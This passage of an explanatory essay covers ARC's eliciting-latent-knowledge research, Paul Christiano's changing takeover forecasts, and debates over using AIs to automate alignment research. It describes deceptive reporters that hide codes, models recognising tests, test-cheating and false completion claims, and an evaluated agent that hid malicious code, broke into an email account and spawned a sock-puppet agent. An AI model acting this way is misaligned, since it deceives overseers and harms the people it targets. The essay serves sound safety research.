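ARC wanted a method that needed only slightly more computation than training an unsafe AI, because developers would have strong incentives to build the unsafe AI if it worked well. With so little extra computation, the helpers might teach people only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulated the best-informed person possible within that limit would pass every test but still miss tampering that relied on knowledge the helpers hadn't taught.

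The predictor has the decisive fact, but the helpers lack the resources to turn it into something a person can follow. In obfuscated arguments, by contrast, neither debater can find the flaw. The counterexample would fail if explaining a prediction took about as many resources as learning to make it, because the helpers could then keep up. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that explaining takes much more, but did not demonstrate it.

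A further step, called imitative generalisation, searches directly for the changes to a person's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. This avoids the slow process of doing science. But the best predictive model might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", and a person who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe. Matching such a model's variables to human concepts is called ontology identification, and ARC made it the focus of its research.

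### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

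One proposal was to penalise the reporter in training when a small change makes its answer change suddenly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The diamond is gone every time, so the direct translator's answer stays the same, but the human simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth attempt. However, a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change suddenly too.

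Other entrants wanted to reward the reporter when a second AI found its answers useful, for example for guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its choice of words. Several proposals tried to prevent this by restricting the possible answers and checking that they were consistent. ARC replied that a reporter could still choose among the possible worlds that fit the video and use that choice as the code. The video doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so even the answer to that question could become part of the code.

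Many people suggested using AI helpers or debates. ARC answered that its human simulator already represented a person with that kind of help, so these proposals needed a new argument for why simulating such a person would be too slow or complicated.

ARC accepted none of the proposals as a full solution. In the discussion of the results, Mark Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, compared with Christiano's estimate of about 50% in the original report.

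### Is the worst case realistic?

One reader of the contest results objected that ARC was excluding the most promising solutions by requiring a method to work for every possible model. Many different models can fit the same data, so a method may have to make assumptions about a model's inner workings that won't hold for all of them. Real networks are also unlikely to reason with a single neat Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues accepted this, and acknowledged that language models might think mostly in human concepts, in which case training on easy questions might be enough to produce an honest reporter.

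They insisted on the worst case because a method might fail quickly. A technique that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could work well until AI reached human level and break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop a replacement. They also thought that messy reasoning would make honest reporting harder, and that a method that failed on a simple Bayes net was unlikely to succeed on something more complicated. Working on paper also let them examine many strategies in the time it would take to test one.

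This is a good reason to look for a method with a guarantee. But it does not show how often training would produce a human simulator, and someone deciding whether to trust a particular model would want to know that. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model knows is some variation on asking it. Asking cannot settle the question, because a human simulator would give convincing answers.

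### Explanations that people do not have to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next set out to explain a model's behavior in a form that a computer could check. It hoped to do this with heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to expect a mathematical result without proving it. For example, treating "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent events leads to a short calculation suggesting that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into making such arguments precise, finding ones that explain a model's important behavior, and checking whether a new instance of the behavior has the same explanation. It identified finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

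The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the vault example. On trusted data, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If the predictor later expects the same picture because someone has tampered with the camera, the usual explanation no longer applies, and a detector could raise an alarm. Nobody would have to understand the explanation, which might be as large as the model itself. The owner would instead trust the method that found and checked it.

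In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that this could work. He began with facts that have no explanation inside a model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does, and the full reason lies in American political history. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will not show whether the model is deceiving them.

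Matolcsi also worried that a search that rewarded better explanations could waste its effort. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and the search could get absorbed in rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Matolcsi's third worry was about explanations that refer to goals. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. People need to rely on such explanations in ordinary life, since nobody traces how each item reached a shop's shelves, and Matolcsi could not see how ARC would decide which ones to accept.

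ARC supported Matolcsi in writing the critique. An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most. For instance, an unusual burglary could change the explanation for why the diamond is safe even if the AI has done nothing wrong. The researcher later agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

By 2026, ARC had a more definite answer to the first objection. In a new reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher wrote that everything inside a computation should have an explanation, and that the method should take only facts about the outside data as given, preferring simple ones. It takes very few of a model's parameters to represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would have to explain it. The researcher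 had not yet tested this idea, and said that doing so would first require explaining networks that work in purely computational settings.

### ARC's position in 2026

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he put at less than even odds. This second bet bears on the 2021 counterexample to AI helpers, in which explaining a model's knowledge could be far harder than acquiring it. ARC's requirements are now somewhat looser, because its explanations no longer have to make sense to a person.

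Current work concentrates on predicting a network's behavior from its internal parameters, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 60 of the first 100 numbers checked score +1 and 40 score −1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. ARC's approach is to expect the unchecked scores to cancel out, which gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If they did not cancel out, ARC would expect there to be a reason, and would add it to the estimate.

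This matters for AI because some failures are rare. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test of 1,000 random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests set in earlier years would never reveal the problem, but analyzing the model's internal workings might. Hilton's team tried several methods of estimating very small probabilities, using language models with one to four layers.

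ARC has also developed an algorithm for simple layered networks that estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling. The result is an average over networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing that a method could recover. Hilton's models were trained, but the task was to estimate how often a rare output occurs. Neither experiment tested whether a method can recover a fact that a large model uses but does not report, which is the case ARC cares about.

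This kind of analysis may also fail on trained networks. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters were scrambled in a similar way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it forms, but it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to turn that structure into a better estimate.

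Anomaly detection, the part of the plan meant to catch the thief in the vault, is mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center overview, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, although many of ARC's researchers still think it can be done.

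## How has Christiano's confidence changed, and where do others stand?

Christiano has given views on whether methods like amplification can work, how likely an AI catastrophe is, and how soon one could happen. His views on timing have changed the most. His confidence in the methods could not fall as much because he never claimed to have a finished one.

### Hopes and estimates, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Christiano was looking for a way to align ordinary machine learning systems. By 2018 he had a candidate, amplification, though he told Yudkowsky he would largely give up on it if either of two hard problems proved impossible. In an interview that year, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People could approve the design and see what happens, or they could refuse whatever they do not understand, which would permanently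 rule out much of what AI could do. He thought competitive pressure was, in a sense, the only reason there was a problem.

In his June 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's view, including that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world could become unrecognisable within years, or even months, of AI's first large effects. But he thought AI systems would speed up alignment research well before they could take over. He also rejected the claim that people could not check such research, arguing that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it.

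That December, he and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture discussed how this checking might work. In Christiano's simplified account, a planning AI proposes actions and a supervisor AI helps people evaluate them. Both are parts of one model and see the same data. Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge plans more complex and dangerous than any it had met in training. Christiano asked why the planner could come up with such plans if the supervisor could not assess them. He did see one way this could happen, which is that the planner might implicitly understand something that the supervisor does not use in its answers. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

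Alfour also worried that a well-aligned model might become part of a larger system, with its own tools and notes, that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would not help much with that. He replied that a safe planner should consider such consequences when choosing its actions.

He was fairly optimistic about getting a warning. He expected that researchers could reproduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, and measure whether their remedies worked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI development by three to six months. In a typical scenario that ended badly, he expected a delay of one to two years.

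In *My views on "doom"* (April 2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AI systems that people build and 7% for later systems built by other AIs. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a figure that also covers disasters without a takeover. He warned that the numbers were imprecise and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the same belief on different days. In an interview that October, he gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure for collecting a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

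### The forecasts of 2026

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano wrote that catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was now a meaningful risk "in the very near term". He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's risk management. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

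One of his reasons was that AI may soon take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. If those AI systems then built even better ones, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

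His other reason was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead an agent to resist control and hide what it has done. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example he gave in November. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. Field also reports that Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix.

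Christiano was in Toronto that week to give the Hinton Lectures, three public talks hosted by Hinton. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He gave further estimates in his interview with Patel, published on 16 November. These are the main figures from 2023 and 2026:

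| Date | Event | Period | Assumption about development | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No fixed date | None stated | 22% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | As fast as possible | About 50% |
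| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |

Takeover and irreversible loss of control are similar enough to compare, but the estimates rest on different assumptions. The September figures allow for a possible slowdown by developers or governments, while the coin-flip estimate assumes there is none. In the interview, Christiano said the one-year risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

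The one-year figures may not show any change between September and November, because 4% is already proportionally nearer to 10% than to 1%: 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. The three-year figures do suggest an increase. If full-speed development carries a 50% risk, the overall risk could be 15% only if the chance of full-speed development were at most 30%, even if slower development were perfectly safe. Christiano told his audience that the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments intervened. He also said in September that his numbers were subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

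The change since 2023 is easier to see in Christiano's timelines. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere by 2030. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, commented that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. The September estimate of a 15% risk over three years fits this reading, because it could be most of the earlier 22% risk, expected sooner. The coin-flip estimate is well above 22%, but it assumes the fastest possible development. Christiano also thinks speed adds to the danger, because it makes alignment harder and leaves less time to correct mistakes.

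Christiano has become less confident that people will be able to slow down when they need to. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he thinks AI development should probably slow down immediately, until people have built reliable ways to slow it later. He meant pausing the training of bigger and smarter models, not abandoning AI. AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which could be less time than the delays he had predicted in 2022. He told Patel that a delay would also be risky because the leading companies' security is weak, so someone might steal a powerful model, or the techniques for building it, while its developer waited.

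### The plan to have AIs solve alignment

In Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. After that, in Patel's words, the hope is that "the AIs figure out the solution" during the period of rapid progress. Christiano's doubts about methods predate his alarm about the next year. In 2021 he gave only about even odds to a full solution to ELK, and in 2026 he gave less than even odds to one of ARC's two main bets.

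The hope that AIs will solve alignment brings back the problem he started with. An AI might produce a long argument that its successor is safe, and people might have to decide whether to act on it without being able to follow it, like the people in his 2018 example who had to approve a particle accelerator.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this plan in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, where he distinguished evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its contents or ask who wrote it and how, and people usually do both. A researcher reading a colleague's paper also has evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. That evidence is harder to get for an AI, which may have learned to please its evaluators, so the AI's work needs closer checking.

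Amplification and debate strengthen output checks, but Carlsmith doubted that they would always go far enough. A huge team of ordinary crowdworkers would probably struggle to assess a new result in string theory, even if they divided up the task and AIs debated each part. He stressed that the immediate aim is only to build AIs that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Checking work at that level should be much easier than checking a superintelligence's work.

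When people cannot check an AI's output well, they have to judge the process that produced it. They must predict how the AI will behave on work they cannot check from how it behaves on work they can check, and from what they can learn about its internal workings. But an AI that is deliberately deceiving people could behave well in the tests. According to Gibbs, Christiano warns that AI systems can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want.

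Carlsmith was most optimistic about experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. He was more worried about conceptual work, which people can test only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples of conceptual work included the original papers on amplification and debate. He proposed automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

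In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even a large body of sound experiments could mislead people. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous AI the chance to take over just to see whether it tries, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and combine the results into an overall estimate of risk. If a deceptive model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing them all. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a deceptive model passes every test whenever that assumption is wrong, the chance is about 1 in 20. Treating the tests as independent would then understate that chance by a factor of about 5,000, even if every result were reported accurately.

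Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make this harder, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce far more evidence than people can compare. Later work often exposes errors in other sciences, but in alignment, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

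They cite early signs from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These figures show that current training produces models that will present bad work as good. They do not show that oversight has already failed, because people can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) explained why success with present models may not last. When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable, they have ground truth, a reliable answer to check their methods against. They can find a fault, change the training and see whether the fault has gone. They lose that check when a model's actions are too complex to understand. Hubinger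 thought most models at the time were pretty well aligned, and that people could still understand their work by reviewing it directly, although long records sometimes called for help from another AI.

Christiano was most worried about training AIs on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so training could favour agents that seek power and hide their aims to avoid correction. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%, and in 2025 it was still his greatest concern, although developers had done little of it.

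Hubinger supported using AIs for alignment research but did not think people could leave the hard parts to them. Developers would first have to align the AI doing the research, which might require solving some of those same problems. People who had not worked on the problems would also struggle to say what they wanted from the AI or to judge its progress, and a race between developers might leave too little time at the end. He proposed practising on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, because the right answer would be known. He also hoped interpretability could preserve some ground truth, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test but no better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

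### Irving and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the original debate paper with Christiano and Amodei and also co-wrote Bowkis and colleagues' paper, still works on scalable oversight. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute argument he had about it with Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

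Yudkowsky objects that the plan of using AIs for alignment research is a case of "garbage in, garbage out". If people cannot reliably tell good alignment research from bad, their ratings will contain errors, and an AI trained on those ratings will learn to produce whatever convinces them. He has asked supporters for a simple principle that gets around this problem, rather than a diagram with so many parts that nobody can find the flaw.

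He also expects little time for trial and error. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that in about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI improves as quickly at alignment research, there may be only a short period when AIs are good enough to help and people can still check their work. The statement concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

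Irving's best answer is that a protocol can get more out of human judgment than a person could provide directly. In comments on his research, he describes debate as a shortcut through a calculation that would take an exponential amount of work to do in full. If the full calculation would give safe answers even with some errors, the remaining task is to train models to debate properly. Two copies of the same model have roughly the same knowledge, so it should be hard for one to hide a flaw from the other, especially if the other has access to its reasoning.

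He acknowledges that systematic human bias could make even the full calculation unsafe, especially when people are judging alignment research, because he says they "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. Some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of bias, and he wants more work on finding them. Yudkowsky and Irving agree that human judges make systematic mistakes, but disagree about whether anyone can design a procedure that keeps those mistakes out of the result, and whether existing institutions could do it in time.

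Irving does not think current methods are enough. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Sequent, the research organisation Irving co-founded in June 2026, said that experiments at AI companies were unlikely to give confidence in a superintelligence before anyone trained it. It is pursuing several theoretical and experimental projects, any of which could fail, and expects theory to help automated researchers filter out bad ideas. The organisation, now called Resolution, has a $160 million grant to make progress on alignment or find evidence of why it is hard. Of that, $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs.

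Slowing down would give this research more time. Irving told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people in the world could probably bring about a slowdown if they all agreed, though getting them to agree would be hard.
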